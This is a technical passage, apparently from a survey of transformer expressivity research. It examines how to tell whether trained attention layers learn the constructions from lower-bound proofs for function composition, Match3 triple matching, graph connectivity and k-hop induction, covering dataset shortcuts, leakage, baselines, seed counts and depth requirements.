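A trained layer that composes functions or finds triples may be running the construction from the proof, another correct algorithm, or a shortcut, and one accuracy figure is not enough to distinguish them. The evidence that narrows the possibilities is, from weakest to strongest, accuracy on new examples from the training distribution, accuracy at unseen lengths, the dependence on depth or width that the theory predicts, the expected intermediate quantities inside the network, and the expected weights up to symmetry.

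### What each kind of evidence rules out

High in-distribution accuracy shows that training did not fail and, if the test examples are new, that the network did more than memorize. At short lengths, test examples often also appear in the training data. In some runs, Altabaa and colleagues trained on 65,536 examples with eight-bit inputs. Only 256 such inputs exist, so a lookup table would have passed the test.

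A model that has learned a shortcut can still pass a test on new examples if they resemble its training data. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) trained two-layer transformers to decide whether a path connects each pair of nodes in a graph. The training graphs had 20 nodes, and each possible edge was present with probability 0.08. The networks almost always got every pair right on new graphs of this kind, but almost never on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains or two separate ten-node cliques (groups in which every node has an edge to every other). More layers and an extensive hyperparameter search did not help.

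Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to a degree-based rule, which treats two nodes as connected if both have many neighbours. This rule works well on sparse random graphs, because most nodes with several neighbours belong to the same large component. In the two cliques, every node has nine neighbours, so the rule wrongly treats nodes in different cliques as connected.

Accuracy at unseen lengths rules out lookup tables, because no table built in training covers the longer inputs. Altabaa and colleagues trained networks on sizes from 8 to 32 and tested them at sizes up to 256. But some shortcuts work at every length. In the majority example, the network that reads only the first eleven bits would do just as well on strings of a thousand bits if they came from the same biased generator.

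Failure at longer lengths is ambiguous too. Altabaa and colleagues found that the ability to follow a single induction hop carried over to size 256 in only 5 of the 27 combinations of model size and position encoding they tried. A network could run the right algorithm at its training lengths and fail at longer ones only because it has never seen the position vectors for the added positions. In function composition, a longer table also contains new numbers, whose embeddings have never been trained. In their lookup tasks, Altabaa and colleagues avoid this by letting queries refer only to the first 20 positions. That changes the task, so they do not compare those results with the theories' predictions.

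Trained models are less likely to match a predicted dependence on depth or width by accident. Ye and colleagues study a simplified "disentangled" transformer in which each layer appends its output to the vectors instead of adding it, and ReLU replaces softmax. Each attention step multiplies three copies of the layer's input, one each for the queries, keys and values. If the input records which nodes lie within distance r of each other, the product can record which lie within 3r. L layers can therefore reach distance 3<sup>L</sup>, and they prove that every such model with nonnegative weights fails on some graph that requires distance 3<sup>L</sup> + 1. Trained models were at least 99% accurate on pairs of nodes up to distance 9 with two layers and up to distance 27 with three, but not beyond.

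We would not expect a rule based on degrees to work at distance 9 and fail at distance 10, so this result is strong evidence against it. The result does not identify the algorithm, though, because the limit applies to every algorithm that the architecture can run. The two experiments also differed in graph size, with 24 nodes for two layers and 64 for three, so training both depths on the same graphs would be a cleaner test. Two ten-node chains contain no distance above 9, so a limit of this kind cannot explain why two-layer networks failed on them.

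For function composition, the Strassen construction uses vectors of length six for tables of any size n, while a standard layer must pass about n log<sub>2</sub> n bits to compute every composition correctly. As n grows, the smallest width that reaches a given accuracy should therefore stay roughly flat for Strassen attention and rise for standard attention.

Two correct algorithms can differ in the intermediate quantities they compute. After the first layer, one of the two-layer solutions for composition has g(x) at the last token, and the other has h(g(1)), h(g(2)) and so on in the first table. In a Strassen layer, attention should concentrate on the pair of positions x and n + g(x). A network can contain a quantity without using it, so changing the quantity and observing the output is more convincing than only detecting it in the network.

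Weights that match the proof's are the strongest evidence, but the comparison must first allow for symmetry. Ye and colleagues do this for a one-layer model on eight-node graphs by finding the closest weight matrix that treats all nodes alike. This matrix splits into a part that multiplies adjacency matrices, which is the intended algorithm, and a part that computes statistics from node degrees, which is the shortcut. The size of each part shows how much of the network serves each purpose. A poor match proves much less than a good one, because a network could run the composition algorithm with much smaller attention scores than the proof's, and its weights would look quite different.

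### Shortcuts in the composition data

Kozachinskiy and colleagues trained their models on a yes-or-no version of function composition. The input is the table of a function f on the numbers from 0 to n − 1, and the question is whether f(f(0)) = 0. If the answer is yes, entry f(0) of the table is 0, so a model could skip the composition and answer yes whenever the table contains a 0.

The scores below estimate how well that would work. They are new calculations, not figures from the paper, and assume that half of the examples are positive and that the negative tables are otherwise uniformly random.

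The rule is right on every positive example. In a negative example, entry 0 cannot be a 0, because f(0) = 0 would make f(f(0)) = 0 as well. Entry f(0) cannot be a 0 either. Each of the other n − 2 entries avoids 0 with probability 1 − 1/n, so the accuracy is

$$\frac12+\frac12\left(1-\frac1n\right)^{n-2}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac12+\frac1{2e}\approx 0.684 .$$

The rule's accuracy is 69% at n = 30 and settles at about 68% for long tables. Counting the zeros does not improve it. In long tables, c zeros are c times as likely in a positive example as in a negative one, so a single zero is uninformative and two or more make a positive example more likely. The rule already answers yes whenever there is at least one zero. Testing at longer lengths would not expose the rule either, since its accuracy barely changes with n.

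One standard attention layer could do much better than 68% and still not handle composition in general. Suppose one head reads f(0), another counts the zeros, and a third averages their positions. If there is exactly one zero, the MLP only needs to check whether its position equals f(0). If the model answers no when there are no zeros and yes when there are two or more, it errs only on negative tables with at least two zeros, so its accuracy is 88% at n = 30. If another head averages the squares of the positions, the MLP can also find the positions when there are exactly two zeros, and the accuracy rises to 97%.

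This does not contradict the lower bound. Its proof relies on tables with arbitrary patterns of yes and no, including ones where half the entries point to yes. A random table has about one zero, so random data almost never contain the instances that are hard for one layer.

How an experimenter generates positive examples can add a simpler shortcut. Suppose someone draws random tables and keeps those with f(f(0)) = 0. The probability that f(0) = 0 is 1/n, and the probability that f(f(0)) = 0 is about 2/n, so about half of the positive tables start with 0. A model that looks only at the first entry would score about 75% on a balanced dataset.

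Several changes would prevent these shortcuts. The model could output the value of f(f(0)), as in the original task, instead of yes or no. If the two functions have separate random tables, the best constant answer is then right only 1/n of the time. If the question stays yes-or-no, about half of the table entries can be zeros, with f(0) never 0. A rule that counts zeros would still score about 57% at n = 30, because tables whose answer is yes have, on average, one more zero than those whose answer is no.

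Matched pairs remove even that advantage. Each pair starts with a positive table where f(0) ≠ 0. Swapping the 0 in entry f(0) with a nonzero number from any entry other than entry 0 changes the answer to no. For example, the table (3, 1, 4, 0, 2) has f(0) = 3 and f(3) = 0, so the answer is yes. Swapping entries 1 and 3 gives (3, 0, 4, 1, 2), where f(3) = 1 and the answer is no. Both tables contain the same numbers, so any rule based only on counts gives them the same answer and is right on exactly one table in each pair. The chains and cliques of Ye and colleagues control for node degrees in a similar way.

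### Reordered lists in the Match3 data

For Match3, Kozachinskiy and colleagues generated about 5,000 base lists and reordered them to obtain 50,000. They split the data at random after this reordering, with 90% for training and 10% held out. Reordering a list moves each label with its number but does not change any label. A model that recognizes which numbers a list contains could therefore recall the labels from training without looking for triples.

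If each base list has ten orderings, and each ordering lands in the training set with probability 0.9, then nearly every held-out list has a reordering in the training set. On average, about eight of its nine other orderings are there, and the chance that none of them is there is 0.1<sup>9</sup>, or one in a billion. This calculation is again not from the paper.

Kozachinskiy and colleagues label the task as "over position-aware permutations", so they don't present it as a test on entirely new lists. The comparison between attention mechanisms is still somewhat useful because they all used the same data. A mechanism's failure is informative, since its training set included these reorderings. But when a mechanism succeeds, the score alone does not show that it would find triples in a new collection of numbers, and a gap between two mechanisms could partly reflect how well they memorize collections.

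The remedy is to split the base lists first and reorder them only within each part, or to draw every list independently. In *Beyond Pairwise Attention*, Amiraslani and Gao (2026) test an attention layer that combines pairwise and third-order scores. For each seed, they draw 30,000 training lists and 2,000 test lists from separate random streams. Some test lists can still be reorderings of training lists by chance. Among test lists without repeated numbers, this would happen for about 3% of lists of six numbers modulo 30, but only about one in 80,000 lists of eight numbers modulo 56.

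### Matching the modulus to the length

Amiraslani and Gao also choose the modulus separately for each list length. For a given number in a list of length N, there are N(N + 1)/2 candidate pairs of partners, since positions may coincide. Each pair has roughly a 1/M chance of bringing the sum to a multiple of the modulus M. The chance that none of them does is about

$$\Pr(\text{label}=0)\approx e^{-N(N+1)/(2M)},$$

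and setting this to one half gives M ≈ N(N + 1)/(2 ln 2). For Match2 there are only N candidates, so M ≈ N/ln 2. They then measure the actual rate of positive labels and pick the modulus on a grid that comes closest to one half. All their rates are within 0.04 of it.

Kozachinskiy and colleagues used a modulus of 37 with lists of about 30 numbers. Applying the formula to uniformly random lists shows how far this is from balance:

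| List length | Candidate pairs | Balanced modulus | Labels equal to 0 if the modulus is 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 21 | 30 | 57% |
| 8 | 36 | 52 | 38% |
| 12 | 78 | 113 | 12% |
| 30 | 465 | 671 | under 0.01% |

On random lists of length 30, a model that always answers 1 would be right more than 99.99% of the time. To include a useful share of zeros, a dataset with these settings has to favour unusual lists, and this creates another shortcut, which is to count the different numbers in a list. By the Cauchy–Davenport theorem, a result about sums of sets modulo a prime, the pairwise sums of any 19 different numbers modulo 37 cover every remainder, so every label in a list with at least 19 different numbers is 1. A random list of 30 contains about 20 different numbers, so the count helps a model predict the labels. How many labels it gets right this way depends on how the experimenter selected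 the lists.

The small modulus also makes the full solution easier for a standard layer, which only needs to record which of the 36 nonzero numbers occur. With a modulus of 671, the same method needs 670 coordinates, one for each nonzero number. Calibrating the modulus to balance the labels also makes the modulus grow with the length of the list, which the lower bound requires.

The dependence on length complicates any test of length generalization. If M stays at 30, which suits lists of six, about 93% of random lists of twelve will have the label 1. If M grows with the list, the network has to handle new numbers and a new rule for which sums count. The experimenter can keep M fixed and construct longer lists with balanced labels, but must then check again for shortcuts.

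### Baselines and control tasks

The simplest baseline is to give the same answer to every input. Altabaa and colleagues correct for it by reporting (a − b)/(1 − b), where a is the model's accuracy and b is the accuracy of the best constant answer. A score of 0 means no better than a constant answer, and 1 means perfect. The correction matters most at short lengths. For three induction hops at n = 8, the answer is "no earlier occurrence" so often that b is 0.68, and an accuracy of 90% gives a normalized score of only 69%.

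Even when labels are balanced, the inputs can contain cues to the answer. For their graph tasks, Altabaa and colleagues drew one positive and one negative question from every graph, so a model could not guess the answer from the number of edges. When the question was whether a directed edge exists, some negative questions reversed an existing edge. For nested brackets, they found it hard to design incorrect strings that rule out shortcuts, so they used only correct strings and had the network predict, after every symbol, which symbols could legally come next.

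A network whose queries and keys are all zero is a good baseline for rules that only count, because it can collect totals but cannot look anything up. Altabaa and colleagues trained such networks alongside the ordinary ones. Amiraslani and Gao ran a similar test inside their combined layer, replacing the learned weights over pairs of partners with a plain average. Accuracy on Match3 with six numbers fell from 97% to 86%. Always giving the same answer scores at most 54% in these experiments. The altered layer still had its pairwise attention and a small MLP, which were evidently enough to reach 86% without picking out any triples. A score of 85% on this task is therefore weak evidence of triple matching.

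A lower-order control task shows whether a failure comes from the triples or from something else in the setup. Amiraslani and Gao ran Match2, which uses pairs, with the same networks and training settings. Standard attention and all the third-order variants were 100% accurate at every reported width, except in one run with standard attention. The optimizer, number encoding and output stage therefore work well enough for pairs.

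The control is imperfect because balancing the labels meant using a modulus of 9 for Match2 with six numbers, compared with 30 for Match3. Match2 was therefore easier both because it involves pairs and because it has fewer distinct numbers. A stricter control would keep the modulus at 30 and plant enough matching pairs to balance the labels. The other control keeps more of the task constant. It compares parity over k bits with the majority of the same k bits, so both tasks require the same reach.

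### How many seeds

Experiments commonly use three or five seeds, which is too few to conclude much from a failure. If all three runs fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level. That upper bound falls to 45% if all five runs fail, and to 14% if all twenty do.

The rule for combining results across runs should depend on the question being tested. Altabaa and colleagues count a task as solved in distribution if at least one of five seeds succeeds at some training-set size. That is sensible for testing whether training can find a solution, but a method that works only 13% of the time would pass a five-run test about half the time. In their length tests, performance on unbounded nesting with one type of bracket carried over to size 256 in one seed of one of the 27 configurations, which proves that training can find a solution but not that it usually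 does.

An average can also hide differences between runs. An average accuracy of 75% might mean that every run got three quarters of the answers right, or that half the runs solved the task and the others guessed. Listing each run's accuracy would distinguish the two and takes one line in an appendix. Amiraslani and Gao give means over three seeds, but when they report how long training took to reach 90%, they also show how many runs reached it.

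### Why short inputs cannot confirm an asymptotic bound

The lower bounds for function composition and Match3 concern how much information a layer can move. At short lengths, almost any layer can move all the information the task requires, so the communication bound would not explain a standard layer's failure. A list of six numbers modulo 30 contains about 29 bits, a list of 30 numbers modulo 671 about 282, and a table of h with 30 entries about 147. Each of these fits within the 544 bits that one head of dimension 16 can pass at 32-bit precision.

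A trained network may fail a test because of its training, or because part of it is less powerful than the theorem allows. In Amiraslani and Gao's Match3 tests, standard attention is followed only by a linear classifier, while the lower bound of Sanford and colleagues allows an arbitrary MLP. The tested networks might therefore fail because they cannot decode attention's output. Amiraslani and Gao don't claim otherwise, and describe their question as whether explicit three-way scores make a task easier to learn within a fixed budget.

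The theorem already has a proof, but experiments can test whether its bound explains a particular failure. For composition, this means training at many lengths and several widths, including lengths where n log<sub>2</sub> n exceeds the number of bits the layer can pass. If communication is the bottleneck, a layer with twice the capacity should handle tables with about twice the value of n log<sub>2</sub> n before its accuracy drops. If accuracy drops much earlier, and the point where it drops barely changes with width, something else is limiting the network.

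This experiment is hard to scale for Match3. Amiraslani and Gao represent each number by sines and cosines of different frequencies, and a complete set for modulus M takes about M − 1 coordinates. Since M grows with the square of the list length, so does the required width. A list of 30 numbers would need about 670 coordinates. They stopped at eight numbers because incomplete encodings of longer lists would have confounded the comparison between mechanisms. The third-order construction in the proof uses only one frequency, but it relies on very sharp attention scores to separate near-misses from true matches. Training may work better with more frequencies and less sharp scores.

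### A checklist

- Write down the construction, any other correct algorithm that fits in the same network, and an observation that would separate them.
- Test at several lengths, with no symbols or position vectors that are missing from training. If this changes the task, compare the results with a theorem about the changed task.
- Measure the label rate at each length. For Match3 on random lists, start from a modulus of N(N + 1)/(2 ln 2).
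- Split the data before reordering, relabelling or otherwise augmenting it, and count the test examples that have an equivalent in the training set.
- Report the scores of the best constant answer, the best rule that uses only counts, and a trained network with uniform attention.
- Include matched pairs with identical counts and different answers, as well as instances of the type that the lower-bound proof uses.
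- Run a lower-order control, such as Match2 for Match3, with the same length, vocabulary, label balance and training budget.
- Before attributing a failure to a lower bound, compare the bits the layer can pass with the bits in the input, and give the network every component that the theorem allows.
- Choose the number of seeds and the rule for success in advance. List every run, and use about twenty seeds before claiming that training rarely succeeds.
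- Before claiming that training found the construction, locate its intermediate quantities in the network and check that changing them changes the answer in the predicted way.

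## Results of training one-layer models on composition and triple matching

Several groups have trained single attention layers on these tasks. In every comparison, the mechanisms that score triples or chains of tokens did better than standard attention, as the theorems would suggest. But the tables and lists in these experiments are too short for the lower bounds to rule out a standard layer, so its poor scores need another explanation.

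### Strassen attention on four tasks

Kozachinskiy and colleagues concluded that trained Strassen attention converges to the solutions in their proofs. They trained one-layer models on simplified versions of function composition, Match3, binary relation composition and quotient binary relation composition. The function tables had 25 to 30 entries, the relations covered 6 to 8 elements (36 to 64 cells per table), and the Match3 lists held 30 to 35 numbers. Each task had 50,000 examples, with a tenth held out for testing. The models had one head and a width of 16, except on Match3, where they had two heads and a width of 128.

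The paper plots median accuracies over eight seeds as curves but does not tabulate them. Strassen attention clearly beat standard attention on all four tasks. Third-order attention can express the same solutions but trained less stably. Triangular attention learned binary relation composition fastest, which makes sense because that search pattern is built into it. It needs tables as input, so it could not run on function composition or Match3.

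The authors hypothesize that Strassen attention may have a smoother loss landscape. The formulas offer one possible reason. In a third-order score, the gradient for a coordinate of a<sub>i</sub> is the product of the matching coordinates of b<sub>j</sub> and c<sub>k</sub>, so it nearly vanishes when either is close to zero. In a Strassen score, the gradient is the sum of those coordinates, so it can stay large when only one is close to zero.

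The "yes" is based on accuracy and speed. Kozachinskiy and colleagues did not inspect the trained weights or the attention patterns, so they found only that training reaches some weights that do well on held-out examples from the same generator. Those weights might implement the proof's construction, but the experiment does not distinguish it from the alternatives. On the composition task, a layer that just locates up to two zeros in the table scores about 97%, so only a score very close to 100% would be evidence of composition.

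The median of eight runs is also the average of the fourth and fifth best, so three runs could fail completely without changing the curve. If five of eight runs succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 24% to 91%.

The shortfall of standard attention is even harder to interpret. On the composition task, a single standard head of width 16 can implement the rule that checks the position of a lone zero, which is right 88% of the time at n = 30. The head attends equally to entry 0 and to every entry that holds a 0, and passes on their average value, their average position and the average of a marker that is 1 only for entry 0. A standard layer that scores less than 88% has therefore fallen short of what it can represent, and the lower bound does not explain that gap.

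The same is true of Match3, where a layer of width 128 is more than wide enough to record which of the 36 nonzero numbers occur in the list.

### Composition with new random functions

Chakrabarti and colleagues set a better composition test. Their model receives tables for two functions, f<sub>1</sub> and f<sub>2</sub>, on the numbers 1 to 25, along with a number x, for 51 tokens in all. It must output the value of f<sub>1</sub>(f<sub>2</sub>(x)). They draw new random tables for each batch, and the roughly 10<sup>70</sup> possible pairs are far too many to memorize. Always giving the same number would be right 4% of the time, and always giving the most common value in f<sub>1</sub>'s table would be right about 13% of the time (a new estimate for random tables).

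The experiments compared one layer of tree-attention, one layer of standard attention and two layers of standard attention. All three models had width 32 and an MLP with 128 hidden units, and were trained for 100,000 epochs with a batch size of 64. The main text describes models with one head, while the appendix describes models with four.

One tree-attention layer learned the task, as did two standard layers, but one standard layer did not. The tree-attention model has fewer weights than the two-layer network, yet it needed many fewer epochs, and its training loss, averaged over ten seeds, fluctuated less. This is good evidence that training can find a one-layer solution, but the experiment used only one table size. The model also learns a separate vector for every index, so it cannot handle longer tables.

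The proof's construction would fit inside the trained tree-attention model. The construction needs score vectors of length six, and the model's width of 32, split across four heads, leaves eight coordinates for each. It also needs each token's position and value and the squares of both, which the two embedding tables can supply. But again, nobody checked whether the trained model computes its scores this way.

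Chakrabarti and colleagues say that Peng and colleagues' theorem leads one to expect the failure of one standard layer. The theorem doesn't predict this failure at this size, because a table with 25 entries contains about 116 bits, while one head of width 32 can pass 1,056 bits at 32-bit precision.

The network's input encoding is a more likely cause. Each token's vector is the sum of an index vector and a value vector. If a head averages these sums with equal weights, its output preserves how often each value occurs but not which value belongs to which index. To carry the whole table, the head would have to give every index a different weight and pack the entries into the digits of a few numbers, which an MLP with 128 hidden units could hardly unpack. So this network probably cannot represent the solution in a usable form, for a reason the theorem does not cover.

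That explanation is easy to test by giving every combination of index and value its own embedding, which would let plain averaging represent the table in 25 coordinates. If a somewhat wider standard layer then learned the task, the original failure would have come from the encoding. Tree-attention doesn't have this problem because its score compares the value in one token with the index of another, and additive embeddings suffice for that.

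### The cost of the better scores

Chakrabarti and colleagues also timed randomly initialized models on an A100 GPU, in milliseconds for a batch of 64 inputs:

| Model | 20 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard layer | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Two standard layers | 1.78 | 1.76 | 1.78 |
| One tree-attention layer | 1.37 | 1.36 | 1.37 |
| One Strassen layer | 1.59 | 1.59 | 3.40 |
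| One third-order layer | 1.44 | 2.91 | 13.81 |

For composition, one tree-attention layer takes less compute than two standard layers, which also solve the task. Third-order attention needs compute that grows with the cube of the sequence length, and at 100 tokens it already takes ten times as long as tree-attention.

The ratio between the running times of tree-attention and standard attention isn't much evidence of their relative speed in practice, because the sequences tested are too short. Going from 20 to 100 tokens multiplies the number of pairs by 25, yet standard attention takes the same time. At these lengths, the running time is mostly fixed overhead, such as starting each operation on the GPU. A more useful comparison would need sequences of thousands of tokens.

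The same paper tries tree-attention in three-layer networks on COGS, a dataset that tests whether a model can parse sentences with unfamiliar combinations of words and structures. On the generalization set, tree-attention parsed 26.5% of sentences exactly right and standard attention 23.9%, averaged over ten seeds. The standard deviations across seeds are 12.8 and 8.7 points, so the gap of 2.6 points is only about half its standard error. It is therefore not strong evidence for tree-attention, though the paper calls it that. On the ordinary test set, both models got about 97.5%.

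### Triples in lists of six and eight numbers

Amiraslani and Gao give the most detailed numbers for Match3. They trained one-layer models with four heads on 30,000 lists for 40 epochs, or about 4,700 gradient steps. Each list had either six numbers with a modulus of 30 or eight numbers with a modulus of 56. A linear classifier predicted the label from the attention output, with no MLP in between.

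The four mechanisms are standard attention, third-order attention, and two combinations that run both in parallel. One combination adds the two outputs, and the other feeds them to a small MLP inside the attention layer. The table gives mean test accuracy over three seeds, in percent.

| Length | Mechanism | Width 16 | Width 32 | Width 64 | Width 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Standard | 81.6 | 83.5 | 83.0 | 78.3 |
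| 6 | Third-order | 83.6 | 92.1 | 95.8 | 92.7 |
| 6 | Both, added | 83.5 | 92.9 | 99.0 | 97.5 |
| 6 | Both, with MLP | 85.7 | 96.7 | 99.3 | 99.1 |
| 8 | Standard | 70.8 | 74.4 | 76.1 | 73.1 |
| 8 | Third-order | 72.6 | 76.8 | 85.6 | 91.2 |
| 8 | Both, added | 73.4 | 77.6 | 84.8 | 92.1 |
| 8 | Both, with MLP | 74.5 | 79.9 | 85.3 | 92.5 |

All three mechanisms that score triples exceed 90% at width 32 for lists of six and at width 128 for lists of eight. Standard attention never reaches 90%, even at width 256, the largest width tested. It solves the Match2 control almost perfectly with the same training settings.

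Extra parameters do not explain the gap. At width 32, the third-order layer has only 8% more parameters than the standard layer but scores almost nine points higher on lists of six. Quadrupling the standard layer's width makes it perform worse.

The narrow models at length 8 are a special case because every mechanism in them receives an incomplete description of its input. A complete encoding of the numbers modulo 56 takes about 55 coordinates, more than widths 16 and 32 provide. Part of the improvement from width 32 to 64 therefore comes from a more complete input encoding and is not evidence about attention.

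### How far pairs alone can go

Standard attention reached 83.5% accuracy on Match3 but may not have learned any triple matching. The definition of Match3 allows positions to repeat, so some "triples" involve only two different positions and can be found by checking pairs. For example, modulo 30, the number 7 can be counted twice to form a triple with 16, because 7 + 7 + 16 = 30. An even number can also form a triple with another number counted twice, as 8 does with 11, because 8 + 11 + 11 = 30.

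Suppose a model finds every triple of this type and answers no otherwise. Of the N(N + 1)/2 candidate pairs of partners for a position, 2N − 1 involve at most one position besides its own. The model goes wrong only when all of those fail and one of the remaining pairs succeeds, so its accuracy on random lists is about

$$1-e^{-(2N-1)/M}+e^{-N(N+1)/(2M)} .$$

The paper does not include this estimate. An exact count for random lists gives 81% for lists of six with a modulus of 30 and 76% for lists of eight with a modulus of 56. The best scores for standard attention were 83.5% and 76.1%.

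The agreement is close, especially at length 8. It suggests that standard attention learned the part of the task that resembles Match2, plus perhaps a little guesswork, and missed nearly all of the triples with three different positions. About half of the positive labels at length 8 depend on such a triple. Reporting accuracy on those labels would show whether this explanation is right, and would take a few lines of code.

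The accuracy that pairs alone can achieve also changes how to interpret the other results. Third-order attention at length 8 and width 32 scores 76.8%, barely above that baseline. At width 128 it scores 91.2%, so it must be finding many real triples.

The pair-only rule is less accurate on longer lists. With 30 numbers and a modulus of 671, it would be right only about 58% of the time. The simplest fix is to define the task as requiring three different positions.

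A component test in the same paper suggests that selective attention over triples is what matters. Unlike standard attention, third-order attention scores pairs of partners and multiplies their value vectors. Amiraslani and Gao took the version that adds both outputs and replaced the learned weights over pairs of partners with an average, leaving only the multiplication. Accuracy on lists of six at width 32 fell from 92.9% to 83.8%, almost the same as standard attention's 83.5%.

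The internal MLP mostly helps the network learn faster. The combined layer with the MLP took an average of 10.7 epochs to reach 90% on lists of six, compared with 19.3 without it.

### Why the wider standard layer did worse

On lists of six, standard attention scores 83.5% at width 32 and 78.3% at width 128. The standard deviations across seeds are 0.1 and 0.9 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

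A limit on what the layer can represent cannot be the explanation either, because the wider layer can copy the narrower one. The copy has the trained weights of the width-32 layer in one corner of its larger matrices and zeros everywhere else. Its queries must be doubled, because attention divides scores by the square root of the number of coordinates per head, which rises from eight to 32. The input encoding fits in both widths, since a modulus of 30 needs about 29 coordinates. This width-128 layer gives exactly the same answers as the width-32 layer and scores 83.5%.

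Weights that score at least 83.5% exist at width 128, but the model did not reach them, so the five-point drop is due entirely to training.

Widening the standard layer beyond 128, such as to 256, adds no expressive power. A head's scores for this task form a 30 × 30 table, with one entry for each pair of numbers modulo 30. A head with 30 coordinates can produce any such table, and the heads at width 128 already have 32.

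The accuracy of third-order attention also dropped as width increased, but at a slightly larger width. Between widths 128 and 256, it fell from 92.7% to below 82% on lists of six, and from 91.2% to below 85% on lists of eight. Narrower third-order layers scored above 90%, so this drop does not show that wide ones are unable to represent Match3. Likewise, the scores of standard attention alone do not establish what it can represent.

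The learning rate is a possible cause, since a rate that suits the narrow layer may be too high for the wide one. Amiraslani and Gao used the same rate, 0.003, at every width, with no schedule. Their optimizer, Adam, moves each weight by a roughly similar amount per step regardless of the network's width, so a sum over 128 inputs can change about four times as much in one step as a sum over 32.

Overfitting is also possible, but it usually makes test accuracy peak and then decline, which doesn't fit the results well. Using each run's best epoch instead of its last changes no result on the paper's synthetic tasks by more than one percentage point. Training accuracies, or a separately tuned learning rate for each width, would help distinguish the two explanations.

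The width argument proves that a standard layer of width 128 can score above 78.3%, but it gives no reason to think that such a layer can score above 90%. The scores at width 32 could be close to the best that this type of network can do.

### The missing MLP

There is a good reason to suspect a low ceiling, and it lies in the design of the test. A linear classifier that reads attention output directly can use each head in only one way. Every token p<sub>j</sub> contributes some number u(p<sub>j</sub>), the head averages those numbers under its attention weights, and the classifier adds up the results:

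$$\text{contribution of the other tokens at position } i=\sum_{h=1}^{4}\sum_j \alpha^{(h)}_{ij}\,u_h(p_j).$$

The decision at each position depends on the rest of the list only through the sum of four weighted averages, however wide the layer is. No step after attention can check whether two particular numbers both occur.

With the arbitrary MLP that Sanford and colleagues' lower bound allows, a standard layer of moderate width could solve these short lists completely.

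The linear classifier limits third-order attention much less. Each head multiplies two value vectors before averaging, so its output is an average, over pairs of partners, of some function of both numbers, which is already close to the form of the answer.

The comparison is still fair for third-order attention and the version that adds both outputs, which also have no MLP and outperform standard attention by a wide margin. But the version with an internal MLP has an advantage that standard attention did not have. Running all four mechanisms with the same MLP after the attention step would show how much of the gap remains and bring the experiment into the setting of the theorem. Amiraslani and Gao left the MLP out to isolate what attention does by itself.

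### One answer for the whole list

*Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need for Biomolecular Structure Representations* (Ouyang-Zhang, Murugan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on predicting protein structures, includes a smaller Match3 test. The network takes a list of 16 numbers and gives one answer for the whole list, indicating whether any three distinct elements sum to zero modulo 64, so a triple can't use the same position twice.

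They compared standard attention, third-order attention in the form that Roy and colleagues use, and *triangle multiplication*, a mechanism from protein models that uses no attention weights. It keeps a vector z<sub>ij</sub> for every pair of tokens and updates it with a sum over all third tokens:

$$z_{ij}\leftarrow\sum_k (A\,z_{ik})\odot(B\,z_{jk}).$$

All the networks were tiny, with 900 to 1,100 parameters and a hidden dimension of 8. The paper plots accuracy against the amount of training data and the number of layers.

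With very little data, every architecture did poorly. As data and depth increased, standard attention still did worse than the other two. Triangle multiplication did best in shallow networks, ahead of third-order attention, although the computation for both grows with the cube of the list length. Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the vectors it keeps for pairs. These give it a much larger working memory, since it keeps 256 vectors for a list of 16 numbers, while attention keeps 16. The experiment therefore compares amounts of storage as well as ways of combining tokens.

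Balancing the data may also let a network classify some lists without searching for triples. A list of 16 numbers contains 560 triples, and each sums to a multiple of 64 with probability 1/64, so a random list has almost nine matching triples on average. Well under 1% of random lists have none. To make half of the examples negative, an experimenter has to collect or construct very unusual lists, which may have other recognizable features. A list of only odd numbers, for instance, has no matching triple, because three odd numbers have an odd sum. A network could therefore get some of its accuracy by detecting an unusually high share of odd numbers.

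All three architectures received the same lists, so their ranking is still some evidence that standard attention learns this task less readily even with more than one layer, where no one has proved that it must fail.

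## Chains of lookups and the depth they need

The tests on single layers used inputs too short for the lower bounds to apply. Chains of lookups allow a more precise test, because theory predicts how the longest chain a transformer can follow grows with its number of layers.

The standard task of this kind is *k-hop induction*. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024), Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky gave a construction for it and found that networks trained on the task resembled the construction. This was early evidence that training finds the solutions that proofs construct. But in October 2026, Altabaa and colleagues reported that similar networks mostly failed at two hops and always failed at three.

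### The task

A hop starts at a token, finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the same symbol, and moves to the token just after it. If X<sub>i</sub> is the symbol at position i, one hop from i leads to

$$\text{find}(i)=\max\{\,j\le i:\;X_{j-1}=X_i\,\}.$$

The k-hop task repeats this lookup k times and outputs the symbol where the chain ends, or a null answer if any hop finds no earlier occurrence. *Induction heads* in language models perform a single hop when they continue a repeated pattern by copying what came next the last time.

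Take the string "a b c a c b a" and start from the last a:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | a | b | c | a | c | b | a |
| One hop leads to position | – | – | – | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Two hops lead to position | – | – | – | – | 2 | – | 4 |

The previous a is at position 4, so the first hop leads to position 5, which holds c. The previous c is at position 3, so the second hop leads to position 4, which holds a. The third hop leads to position 2, which holds b. A fourth hop fails because there is no earlier b.

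### Doubling the reach of each layer

The construction has one attention head per layer and an embedding of constant size. In the first layer, every token copies the symbol before it. In the second, every token finds the latest token whose copied symbol matches its own, and records that token's position and symbol. The recorded position is where the token's first hop leads. In the example, token 7 finds token 5, the latest token that follows an a.

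From then on, each layer doubles the number of hops covered. In the third layer, token 7 attends to position 5 and reads the pointer stored there, which leads to position 4, two hops from the start. All other tokens do the same in parallel. In the fourth layer, each token attends to the position two hops away and reads the two-hop pointer stored there, which gives four hops. L layers therefore cover 2<sup>L−2</sup> hops.

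The theorem gives the required depth for k hops as ⌊log<sub>2</sub> k⌋ + 2, which allows three hops in three layers. The proof's recursion needs four layers for three hops, because its third layer produces only a two-hop pointer. The recursion matches the formula only when k is a power of two.

A faster variant reaches the stated depth if a head can find the latest earlier copy of a token's own symbol while ignoring the token itself. The first hop leads to the position just after that copy, so each token has its first hop's destination after one layer instead of two. In the second layer, token 7 attends to position 5 and gets the destination of its next hop, position 4. Meanwhile, token 4 attends to position 2 and copies b. In the third layer, token 7 attends to position 4 and copies that b, which is the three-hop answer. With L layers, this variant covers 2<sup>L−1</sup> − 1 hops.

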